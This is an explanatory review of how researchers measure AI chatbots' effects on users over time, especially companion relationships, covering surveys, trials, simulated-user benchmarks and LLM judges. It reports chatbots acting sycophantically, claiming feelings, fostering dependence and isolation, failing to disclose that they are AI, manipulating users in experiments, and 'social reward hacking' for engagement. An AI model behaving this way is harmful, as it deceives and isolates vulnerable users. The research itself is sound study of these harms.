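# Evaluating AI's effects on people under realistic conditions of use, including companion relationships built over time

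## What these evaluations measure and how people use AI as a companion

Studies of AI's psychological and epistemic effects measure changes in how lonely users are, whom they spend time with, what they believe and how sure they are of it. In most safety tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, a tester sends the model a prompt and scores the reply. That is enough to check whether a model will give out instructions for a weapon, but it doesn't measure changes in the user. Many people talk to the same chatbot for weeks or months, and some use it for friendship, romance or emotional support. An AI system used this way is an AI companion, whether or not its company sold it as one.

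Suppose a woman whose relationship is in trouble writes to a chatbot about it every night before she goes to sleep, for two months. In the first week she asks whether she was wrong to cancel a visit to her partner's parents, and the chatbot replies that protecting her own time was reasonable. A tester could send the same message to the model and grade whether the answer insulted her, gave dangerous advice, missed a hint of suicidal thoughts or agreed with her for no good reason. The chatbot's reply would probably pass.

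By the eighth week she has had about sixty of these conversations. She may have stopped ringing her sister and become certain that her partner is to blame for everything, or she may be sleeping better and have worked out what to say in a conversation with her partner that she had put off for a year. Nobody could tell which from the reply in week one. Somebody would have to measure how she is doing more than once and compare her with similar people who used a different chatbot or none. If she is worse off because of the repeated exchange rather than any single output, that is an interaction harm.

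The woman is invented, but her situation is plausible. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center in the United States, draws on a survey in which one respondent reported writing to ChatGPT about arguments with a boyfriend and never raising them with friends. The respondent wrote that the AI "validates my feelings with reasoning".

### Effects on a person and effects on a society

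Psychological effects are changes in a person's state of mind or social life. Researchers use the term psychosocial outcomes for the ones they measure, such as loneliness, mood or hours spent with others. One of the outcomes that worry them most is emotional dependence, in which a person feels they need the AI system and is distressed when it is unavailable. Epistemic effects are changes in what a person believes, how confident they are, or how they form judgements. In the example, losing touch with the sister is a psychological effect, and the new certainty about the partner is an epistemic one.

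Sycophancy, which means affirming a user's views or actions whether or not they merit it, might make someone feel better, make them surer that they are right, or both. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than those with a neutral one, but were not measurably more certain of their views. A study that measured only certainty would have missed the difference in how understood people felt.

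Some effects, such as changes in norms about where people seek advice, occur across a society and would not show up in any one user. If enough people take their quarrels to a chatbot first, their friends get fewer requests for help, and asking a friend may come to seem like an imposition, even among people who have never used a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophantic AI "could reshape patterns of social support at scale". They measured a narrower outcome, which was how inclined each participant was to seek advice from AI and from people. The effect on society is an inference from that result, and a trial of this kind cannot easily test it because the two groups it compares live in the same society. A norm that shifts for everyone shifts in both groups, so the comparison would not detect it.

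Repeated surveys of a whole population are better suited to the job. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's online safety, has started one. For its report *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), pollsters asked 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems. Of these children, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower on a ten-point scale, 16% chose a chatbot. The survey has been run only once, in March 2026, so it gives a baseline but no trend yet.

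American adults do not seem to approve of using chatbots for loneliness, at least for now. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them this way, while 19% said the reverse (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026).

### The main kinds of study

A single-turn test scores one model reply to one prompt. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large single-turn test of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Each model answered 100 prompts, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores text against a written rubric) rated the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning behaviour that invites a social bond, such as claiming feelings or showing signs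 of personal investment. Scores rose by about one point with each year of release. Single-turn testing therefore takes few resources to show how models behave and whether that is changing, but it misses effects on people that build up over time.

A multi-turn test scores a model's behaviour across a conversation in which each turn depends on the earlier ones. A second language model, called a simulated user, usually writes the human side. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) covers 48,540 simulated conversations and 809 metrics of model behaviour. It leaves to future research the harder task of linking that behaviour to what eventually happens to users.

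A different problem in studying people is telling cause from correlation. The JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that those who use AI when emotionally distressed report worse mental health. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the foundation's head of research, Kayla Anderson, cautioned that the data cannot show whether AI use harms students or whether students already in distress turn to AI. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. The groups are then alike on average at the start, so a later difference can be attributed to the conditions. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship.

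Their trial was also longitudinal, meaning it measured the same people repeatedly over time. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A one-session experiment would have measured only the first gap. Longer studies are more prone to attrition, the loss of participants before the end, which can bias a result if the people who leave differ from those who stay. In this trial, 89% of participants finished, which is good for a month of near-daily tasks.

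Researchers often report results as an effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one. That gap of 0.19 points gives *d* = 0.20. On another measure, how much people preferred friends and family to the AI as a source of advice, the groups differed by 0.37 points, but *d* was almost the same, 0.19, because individual answers varied about twice as much. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.20 means that about 58% of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This difference is slight for one person,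 but it could matter across millions of users if it lasts.

Ecological validity is how closely a study's conditions match ordinary life. Participants in the four-week British trial talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes each weekday, or at most 50 minutes a week. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes 467 British and American adults who had chosen to talk to AI socially. They averaged about 5.5 hours a week, with a companion they had had for an average of 19 months. Both figures varied widely between people, but it would still be risky to assume that the trial's findings apply to people who talk to a companion for five hours a week.

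Construct validity is whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. A "loneliness" questionnaire that mostly measures boredom lacks it. A count of "AI companion users" can lack it too, which explains much of the confusion over how many there are.

### How many people use AI this way

Published estimates of how many people use AI as a companion run from 4% to 72%. The surveys cover different countries and ages, but much of the spread seems to come from what the pollsters counted as companion use.

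The Imagining the Digital Future Center found in May 2026 that 27% of American adults who use the internet were AI companion users. The center counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves, so a single request for a funny poem was enough. Of these users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. Those groups make up roughly 8% and 10% of internet-using adults.

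Those smaller numbers are close to what the Pew Research Center found by asking people directly. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Pew's chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* puts the share who use them for companionship at 4%. Adults under 30 use them for emotional support at about twice the average rate, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

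The British figures are higher. Kirk and colleagues surveyed their 2,028 participants before the trial began, and 33% said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. "Social interaction" is broader than anything in Pew's question, and people who sign up for a month of talking to AI may be keener on it than most people, even when the sample matches the census on age and sex.

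Figures for teenagers vary even more. Newspapers most often quote Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), which found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% did so regularly, meaning at least a few times a month. The definition shown to respondents included general chatbots such as ChatGPT when used as companions. A few months later, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, asked 1,458 teenagers about specific activities. Only 12% had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% had used one for casual conversation. The two surveys probably measured different things.

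More recent surveys of young people mostly fall in between. In Common Sense Media's 2026 census, 37% of the children who use AI, or just under a third of all children aged 9 to 17, had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Only 5% of the AI users did so daily. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. The JED Foundation's figure is higher. According to NPR, nearly two-thirds of the students in the foundation's survey used chatbots for schoolwork and also for company or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The surveys' questions differ too much to show whether use among teenagers grew between 2025 and 2026.

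Romance is a smaller but not negligible category. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

Data from the companies seem to contradict this. In one large analysis of ChatGPT use, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection and 0.4% were games or role-play. *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, an article from the United Nations University, argues that these shares debunk the idea that AI is becoming a companion. Similarly, Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, as "affective", a category that covers emotional support, advice and companionship, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

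The small share of personal messages in company data does not contradict the surveys, because surveys count people and the companies count messages or conversations. Someone who sends 200 messages in a month, four of them about a break-up, is a "yes" in a survey, but only 2% of their messages are personal. Even 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is more than 47 million a day. The company data do show that personal talk is a small part of what most people use these products for, which fits the surveys, where occasional users far outnumber daily ones.

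### General assistants and companion apps

Most of this use happens on general assistants, which companies sell for writing, searching, coding and other tasks. Kirk and colleagues found that among the British adults who had sought companionship or support from AI, 68% had used a general assistant and 5% had used a product made for the purpose. Even among the 467 committed social users in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, three-quarters named a general-purpose model as their companion and a fifth named a dedicated app such as Replika or Kindroid.

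Companion apps still matter, though. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 20.2% of its sample had at some time used an AI companion, for example on Replika or Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Nearly a third of those people had tried one only once or twice, while 7.6% of them, or about 1.5% of the whole sample, used one daily. It is unclear why the 20.2% figure is so much higher than the British figure for purpose-made products. It covers any past use rather than just the past year, and some respondents may have counted ChatGPT.

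The two kinds of product also differ in design. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) recorded and annotated the interfaces of five popular companion apps. It found extensive character customisation, game-like features, erotic content and many dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. Much of this is outside the text of the conversation, so a test that scores only replies will miss it, however many turns it runs.

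General assistants pose a different difficulty. People open a companion app for company, so an evaluator can design the test around that use. But a student may ask a general assistant for help with an essay and later ask the same assistant for reassurance. Personal conversations make up only a few per cent of an assistant's traffic, so an evaluator who samples typical prompts will hardly see them.

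## Why tests of single responses miss effects that build up over time

An evaluator who found the personal conversations in an assistant's traffic and scored one reply from each would still learn little about how the users were doing. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that most safety tests cannot detect interaction harms because the tests score isolated replies, treat all users as alike, and measure what a model writes instead of how it affects the reader.

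Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, reported a survey of safety evaluations in which 85.6% tested the AI system on its own, 9.1% studied people using it and 5.3% looked at effects on wider society. Multi-turn tests have become more common since then, but long ones are still rare. According to *EMPATH* (2026), the largest published mental health safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) covers only single exchanges in English. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) lists seven mental health benchmarks that appeared in 2025, none of which examines how a model's behaviour accumulates over an extended conversation.

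Some single-turn tests have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports results on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous requests, for a mental health chatbot called Ash and six general-purpose models. On suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, Ash replied safely 1,999 times out of 2,000 and the other six did so every time. Those scores don't show which model is safest for someone who talks to it every night.

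### Harm that adds up and harm that appears late

Suppose friends invite the woman from the earlier example out twelve times in two months. Each time, she tells the chatbot that she is tired, and it replies that staying in is fine. Each reply is sensible advice for a tired person, so an evaluator could read all twelve and find nothing to mark down. Yet by the end of the two months, she has hardly seen anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues call this kind of harm compositional because it comes from a combination of replies that each look benign. In one of their own examples, a user repeatedly sees slightly biased advice until it shapes whom they hire.

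The idea owes much to Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery's *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (2024). They objected that developers judged chatbots by whether each output was helpful, honest and harmless, which leaves out how a chatbot treats someone over time. A user may not mind an insensitive mistake the first time, but if they take care to correct it and the chatbot keeps repeating it, they may start to feel that nothing they say counts. Alberts and colleagues call their approach interactional ethics and base it on psychological research into people's need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others.

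Harm is emergent when the behaviour that causes it appears only after several turns. If a user asks on the first evening whether the chatbot minds when she logs off, it may answer that it is a computer program. After an hour of affectionate talk, it may tell her that it misses her.

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) looked for 14 humanlike behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or a body, in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models. For nine of the 14, at least half of first appearances came in the second turn or later, where a single-turn test would have missed them. Once a model had behaved this way in one reply, it was more likely to do so in the next. Some of these behaviours, such as using the word "I", are fairly innocuous, so the results are evidence about when behaviour appears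 and only indirectly about harm.

How the user responds also affects how chatbots behave. In the simulated conversations of *SAFE-Teen* (2026), chatbots' failures to keep within proper limits on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when a teenager pushed back on an answer. This happened with more than 80% of the chatbots when they had no special instructions about talking to teenagers.

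Still, models do not always get worse as a conversation goes on, so a longer test will sometimes find nothing that a shorter one missed. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares models deliberately made harmful with an ordinary one. The harmful models' safety scores fell after the second turn, but the ordinary model's stayed high throughout.

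### The quantity that a test should estimate

A little notation makes the gap exact. Call the model *m* and a user *u*. Over some weeks they produce a history *h*, which contains all their messages in order. Each of the user's messages depends on what the model has already written, and each reply depends on what the user has written, so neither could have produced the history alone. Let *Y*(*u*, *h*) be how the user is doing afterwards, for example their score on a loneliness questionnaire. An evaluator wants to know:

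*V*(*m*) = the average of *Y*(*u*, *h*) over users *u* and over the histories *h* that *u* and *m* produce together

The effect of the model is the difference between this average and the same average for another model, or for no model at all. A single-turn test estimates something else:

*S*(*m*) = the average of *s*(*x*, *r*) over prompts *x*, where *r* is the model's reply to *x*

Here *s* is a judge's score for the text. A single-response test reduces the history to one prompt, treats everyone who sends that prompt as the same person, and uses this score in place of the outcome.

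An evaluator can include some of the history by pasting in forty turns of an old conversation and scoring the next reply. This will catch some behaviour that appears late in a conversation. But if a different model produced the old conversation, the user was responding to that model's replies. With the model being tested, the same user would have read different replies, written different messages and perhaps been affected differently.

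Suppose a model never claims to love the user in its first reply, but at each later turn has a 5% chance of doing so if it hasn't already. A single-turn test would find no such claims, however many prompts it included. A 20-turn conversation has 19 later turns, so the chance that the claim never appears is 0.95 to the power of 19, or about 38%. The claim would appear in the other 62% or so. A five-turn test would find it in about 19% of conversations.

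The answer also depends on the mix of users. Suppose that half of users never elicit the claim and the other half face a 10% chance at each later turn. The average chance at the second turn is still 5%, but the claim now appears in only 43% of 20-turn conversations. All of these are with the second group, 86% of whom see it. An average improvement can also include people who were harmed. If nine in ten users become one point less lonely and the tenth becomes five points lonelier, average loneliness still falls by 0.4 points. Evaluators therefore need results for particular groups as well as the overall figure.

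Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety rating depends on who the user is in *Safe for Whom?*. They collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLM judge rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile. Professionals wrote the profiles to represent low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. Replies that scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable.

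Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to the prompt, as users might do by explaining their circumstances, but the gap did not fully close. They did not formally validate the judge against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. They also measured the safety of the advice, not what happened to people who followed it.

The choice of *Y* also needs care. The easiest outcome to collect is the user's rating of the chatbot, but months of conversation can change what the user wants from it. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, criticise AI developers for treating people's preferences as fixed. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean making AI systems serve human goals while accounting for how system and user influence each other. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses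 social cues to win longer conversations or better ratings but harms the user's long-term well-being. If the woman rates her chatbot more highly in the eighth week than in the first because she has come to depend on it, an evaluator who uses her ratings as *Y* will record an improvement.

### From model behaviour to human impact

To choose a good outcome measure, an evaluator needs a hypothesis about how the model affects people. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend framing this hypothesis as a causal chain in which the model's properties shape its behaviour, and that behaviour affects the user, from moment-to-moment interaction to deeper patterns of perception and decision-making.

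In the woman's case, the company might have trained the model on users' approval, so that it tends to agree with her. Its agreement makes her feel understood and surer that her partner is to blame, so she stops asking her sister, who might have disagreed. Any of these steps could fail. The training may have had less effect than expected, or she may discount the chatbot's agreement because she knows it agrees with everyone. A study that measured only how often she rang her sister might find no change, without showing which step failed.

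Ibrahim and colleagues set out three principles for designing a study: choose a realistic scenario, measure the effect on people, and decide how people will take part.

A test scenario needs to specify the user's purpose and how they use the model. One way to sort harmful uses is by purpose and by who gets hurt. A user may set out to harm others, for example by planning a biological attack, or may harm others without meaning to, for example by trusting a model's biased judgement about a job applicant. A user may also be harmed by their own use, for example by relying on an empathetic chatbot and putting off professional help. Ways of using a model include doing a task together, delegating it, asking for suggestions, dividing up a project, and talking with no set goal. Companion use is mostly talk with no set goal, and the user is the person most at risk. Many existing multi-turn tests instead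 assume a malicious user who is trying to make the model misbehave.

Evaluators can measure the effect on people by giving them questionnaires or recording what they do. Suggested measures include a standard scale of how much someone regrets a decision, the number of questions a user asks, and whether the user later follows the model's advice. Evaluators can also score what the person and the model produced together, although this suits tasks such as essay writing better than companion relationships.

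Researchers can study people directly, analyze logs of their past conversations, or use simulated users in their place. Logs show how people use AI in ordinary life on a large scale, but it is hard to establish causes from them. Controlled studies can establish causes, but they are expensive and take place in artificial conditions. Simulations avoid exposing vulnerable people to harm, but the simulated users may not behave as those people would.

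### The case for testing outputs

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed evaluating an AI system in three layers: the system itself, people's interactions with it, and its effects on society. A test of the system can show that it produces falsehoods, but whether anyone believes them depends on who reads them and in what setting. Whether public knowledge suffers depends partly on institutions such as fact-checkers. Weidinger and colleagues called tests of the system "critical, but insufficient", but still valued them as an early indicator of harm.

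Output tests are cheap enough to cover a hundred models, as the one for relationship-seeking behaviour did, and evaluators can rerun them whenever a company updates a model. When a trial follows people for months, the company may replace the model before the trial ends. Output tests also don't expose anyone to a harmful model.

Changes in an output score are also easier to explain. If the score shifts well beyond its usual variation after an update, the update is very probably the cause. A person's loneliness, however, depends on their job, health, family and much else. Even in a randomised trial these influences add noise, so detecting a small effect takes many people. A trial needs about 390 people in each group to detect a difference of *d* = 0.20 by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm). For *d* = 0.10 it needs about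 four times as many. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in medicine, where many other factors also affect the outcomes that matter most, such as death rates.

There is a moral argument for judging outputs as well. A reply that encourages suicide is objectionable whether or not a trial has shown that it causes harm. Likewise, a company that releases a manipulative chatbot wrongs its users even if none of them changes their mind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call this process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, which occurs when manipulation succeeds and leaves the person worse off. They also point out that a model's behaviour is what developers can measure reliably before release.

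Evaluators can also make output scores more informative by estimating how many people a fault might reach. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a test of replies to American adolescents with mental health problems. The test weights each model's shortcomings by how severe the problem is, how common it is, and how many adolescents probably ask that model for help. Developers can use the weighted scores to decide what to fix first, but the scores are not an estimate of how many adolescents come to harm.

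These arguments for output tests are strong when the fault is visible in the text. They are much weaker for compositional harm, because a judge who reads the woman's twelve replies one at a time would find no fault in any of them.

### Output scores as proxies for human outcomes

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a way to get some of the benefits of both approaches. Researchers would first run experiments with people to establish that a particular model behaviour has a particular effect on them. Evaluators could then test models for that behaviour alone, cheaply and often. Medical researchers do something similar when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting to see who has a stroke.

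Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues ran this kind of validation in their study of humanlike behaviour. They randomly assigned 1,101 adults to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, one that showed the behaviours often and one that showed them rarely. On a 5-point scale of how humanlike the chatbot seemed, people rated the first version 4 on average and the second 3.25. This is good evidence that the behaviours the benchmark counts affect how people see a model, but such a short conversation cannot show whether people who see a chatbot as humanlike go on to depend on it.

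The results for manipulation are less encouraging. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the experiments on public policy, they told two versions of the model to persuade people, but told only the first to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. An LLM judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions were more persuasive than a set of information cards on several measures, but they did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

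People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who read attacks on other groups were more likely to. These correlations do not show which tactics work, since the model may have used guilt more with people who were already resisting. Instructing the model to manipulate people did affect some measures in the experiments on investments and food supplements. But in the policy experiments, the number of manipulative tactics would have been a poor predictor of how many people changed their minds.

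Even a correlation between a score and an outcome would not be enough to validate the score as a proxy. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) examines the related question of when outcomes generated by a language model can stand in for those of real people. Its starting point is that a treatment can affect the generated outcomes differently from the human ones. For output scores, the most useful check is whether changes to a model that improve the score also improve people's outcomes by a predictable amount. Statisticians call this trial-level surrogacy, and *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) is about applying it to tests of language models. For companion use, the check would require a series of trials, each comparing versions of a model and following people for weeks.

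Even a proxy validated on British adults might mislead an evaluator in India. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's responses in India differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Proxies can also stop working once companies train their models to do well on them. Suppose a trial shows that people become more dependent on a chatbot that says "I missed you", and a company then trains its model never to say it. The model's score improves at once, but if it now asks users when they are coming back, they may be just as dependent as before. Researchers would have to repeat the trial to find out.

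## Tests with simulated users

Between trials, evaluators can use simulated users to check how a chatbot behaves over a conversation. These tests produce only transcripts. Their value depends on whether the simulated user writes what a person would write and whether the LLM judge scores the transcripts correctly.

### From a concern to a score

The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which a group led by the MIT Media Lab and several partners released in October 2026, bases its metrics on concerns, or constructs, such as emotional dependence, taken from expert submissions or older benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 breaks each construct down into draft metrics that each describe one observable chatbot behavior, and researchers then revise, merge or discard the drafts. A model passes one of the 460 positive metrics by doing something desirable, such as encouraging the user's friendships,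 and one of the 349 negative metrics by not doing something undesirable, such as claiming to have feelings about the user.

Next, GPT-5.6 Sol writes three scenarios for each metric and adapts each for a teenager and an adult. A scenario describes a persona, the persona's reason for talking to the chatbot, and anchors, which are objectives for particular turns. In one example, a learner who can't choose between a design course and a programming course wants the chatbot to decide. The learner's anchor for the third turn is to stress that enrolment closes soon. The metric tests whether the chatbot still invites the learner to weigh up the options. Anchors make the test more repeatable. When the developers ran the same scenarios several times, pairs of runs differed on 6.1% of the objectives they covered with anchors, compared with 18.9% without them.

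Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user. It writes a private plan before each message, keeps the message short and reveals details gradually. A program then adds some typing errors. The simulated user's hidden goal is to make the chatbot fail the metric, and it has instructions to change tactics if the chatbot deflects. The conversation lasts at most six turns.

GPT-5.6 Luna then judges the transcript. Its prompt includes the conversation and a definition of the behaviour, but not the simulated user's instructions or whether the behaviour counts as good or bad. It decides only whether the behaviour is present, and a program turns that verdict into a pass or a fail. Each metric has 60 conversations, covering three scenarios, two age groups and ten models, for a total of 48,540. Finally, human experts check samples of the scenarios, conversations and verdicts.

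### What the models did under pressure

The ten models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1% of the others. On psychological metrics, the figures were 68.8% and 44.6%. The two sets of metrics test different behaviours, so the gap doesn't prove that restraint is harder for models than helpfulness. The best and worst models were 16 percentage points apart on desirable behaviour but 39 points apart on avoiding undesirable behaviour, so comparing chatbots only on how supportive they are would miss most of the difference between them.

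One conversation in ImpactBench resembles the case of the woman who stopped ringing her sister. The simulated user felt unheard because their sister had responded to complaints about work with unwanted advice. When the user asked whether Gemini 3.7 Flash understood them better than the sister did, the chatbot first distinguished its replies from human understanding. When the user pressed the point, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". It also disclosed that it had no human empathy, so a test that checked only for that disclosure would have passed it.

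Some results on companionship look alarming, but each rests on only three basic scenarios. Chatbots avoided soliciting further engagement in one of 60 conversations (1.7%), pet names and terms of endearment in eight, and encouraging social isolation in 14. Near-universal failure can also be a sign of a badly defined metric. On one set of metrics about intruding on users' planning, every model failed every time, and the developers want to audit the definitions and verdicts before they blame the models. The 1.7% figure may have a similar problem, because a judge might count "let me know how it goes" as soliciting engagement, although a good friend would say it too.

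MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* states that its scores do not estimate how often the tested behavior occurs in ordinary use. The scores also do not directly measure effects on users. Human reviewers judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot in 70.9% of the conversations they sampled, whereas most real users aren't trying to make a chatbot fail. It is unclear how much this pressure affects the results. In a smaller experiment, the judge found failures in 39.8% of conversations with the adversarial instructions and 35.9% without them, a difference that chance could explain.

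The comparison of teenage and adult personas also needs care. With teenage personas, models were 20 percentage points less likely to give emotional support that showed no signs of fostering dependence, such as claims of affection. This would be alarming if it held up, but each age group had only 30 conversations on this metric, so the gap amounts to six. When the negative metrics for emotional dependence were combined, the difference between the age groups could be due to chance.

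### How far to trust an LLM judge

Ten reviewers from the project checked 87 of the judge's verdicts. They agreed with 70, disagreed with six and were unsure about 11. The developers also recruited 19 outside experts in fields such as psychology and communication, whose majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

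κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The developers report a kappa of 0.667. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time, and that the judge's actual agreement was two-thirds of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

The experts often disagreed. On four metrics that several of them rated, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the metric. They agreed least about whether a chatbot had helped someone learn step by step. No judge, human or machine, can be very accurate about a behaviour that experts can't agree on. The outside experts also doubted the metrics' construct validity. They considered the sample conversations adequate tests of the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments.

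A judge can also be inconsistent. When GPT-5.6 Luna scored the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them. It was also one of the ten models being tested, and it ranked second to GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in the same family, on both desirable and undesirable behaviour. The ranking may be fair, but a judge from another company would have made it more convincing. Ibrahim and colleagues used judges from three companies in their study of humanlike behaviour, and counted a behaviour as present only when at least two judges found it.

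The harm from a judge's mistakes depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a judge catches 95% of the conversations in which a chatbot claims to love the user, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the claim appears in half of a set of stress tests, 95% of the flags will be correct. If it appears in 1% of ordinary conversations, only about 16% of the flags will be correct, because false alarms from the other 99% outnumber the correct flags. A judge that works well on a stress test may therefore be nearly useless for finding rare behaviour in ordinary conversations, unless people check what it flags.

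### Simulated users who mean no harm

Ibrahim and colleagues built AnthroBench, a test in which the simulated user isn't trying to make the chatbot fail. They wrote 120 casual questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" Gemini 1.5 Pro then fitted each question to eight situations, two each from friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. In one, the question about childhood comes from someone who is burnt out and misses being young. Gemini also played the user for five turns.

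Humanlike behaviours were most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, where people are most likely to want company. The four models, all from 2024, behaved similarly. Each used first-person pronouns and validated the user's feelings in more than half of its messages, but claims to have a body or a personal history were much less common.

In the validation experiment, the 1,101 participants also described the chatbot in their own words, and a language model estimated whether the wording suited a person or a thing. The median description of the more humanlike version was four times as likely to suit a person as a thing, compared with three times for the less humanlike one. This agrees with participants' ratings. But Ibrahim and colleagues had instructed the two versions to behave very differently, while the released models behaved much alike, so it remains uncertain whether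 users would notice the smaller differences between models available to them.

### Messages from real users

Another way to avoid an artificial user is to take messages from real chats. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a design code for chatbots with help from psychologists and trust-and-safety specialists. Under the code, a chatbot shouldn't claim a body or a private life, flatter people unprompted, offer itself as a replacement for human relationships, or prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for. They then searched WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, for casual opening messages whose replies broke the code.

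The search left only 322 such messages from 3.2 million prompts, 1.4 million of which were in English. The team added 647 more by having language models rewrite other real messages to make a breach more likely. When seven annotators saw a real message beside a rewritten one, they picked the real one only 29% of the time, so the rewrites evidently pass for real. They may even match people's idea of a typical message better than real ones do.

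The resulting 969 messages come with 3,147 checks, each testing whether a reply breaks a particular rule. A check was included only if at least one of three older models had failed it, so these too are difficult cases and don't show how often chatbots break the rules in ordinary use. The results do show large changes over time. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%, the lowest rate of the 26 models. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, although both outscore Grok-4.7 on a general index of capability. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made no difference to its failure rate.

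The chatbots' most persistent fault is failing to disclose that they are AI when the user seems to be treating them as a person. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of these checks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did 16 points worse on them than the previous Opus model in the study. For companion use, these checks matter more than the overall score.

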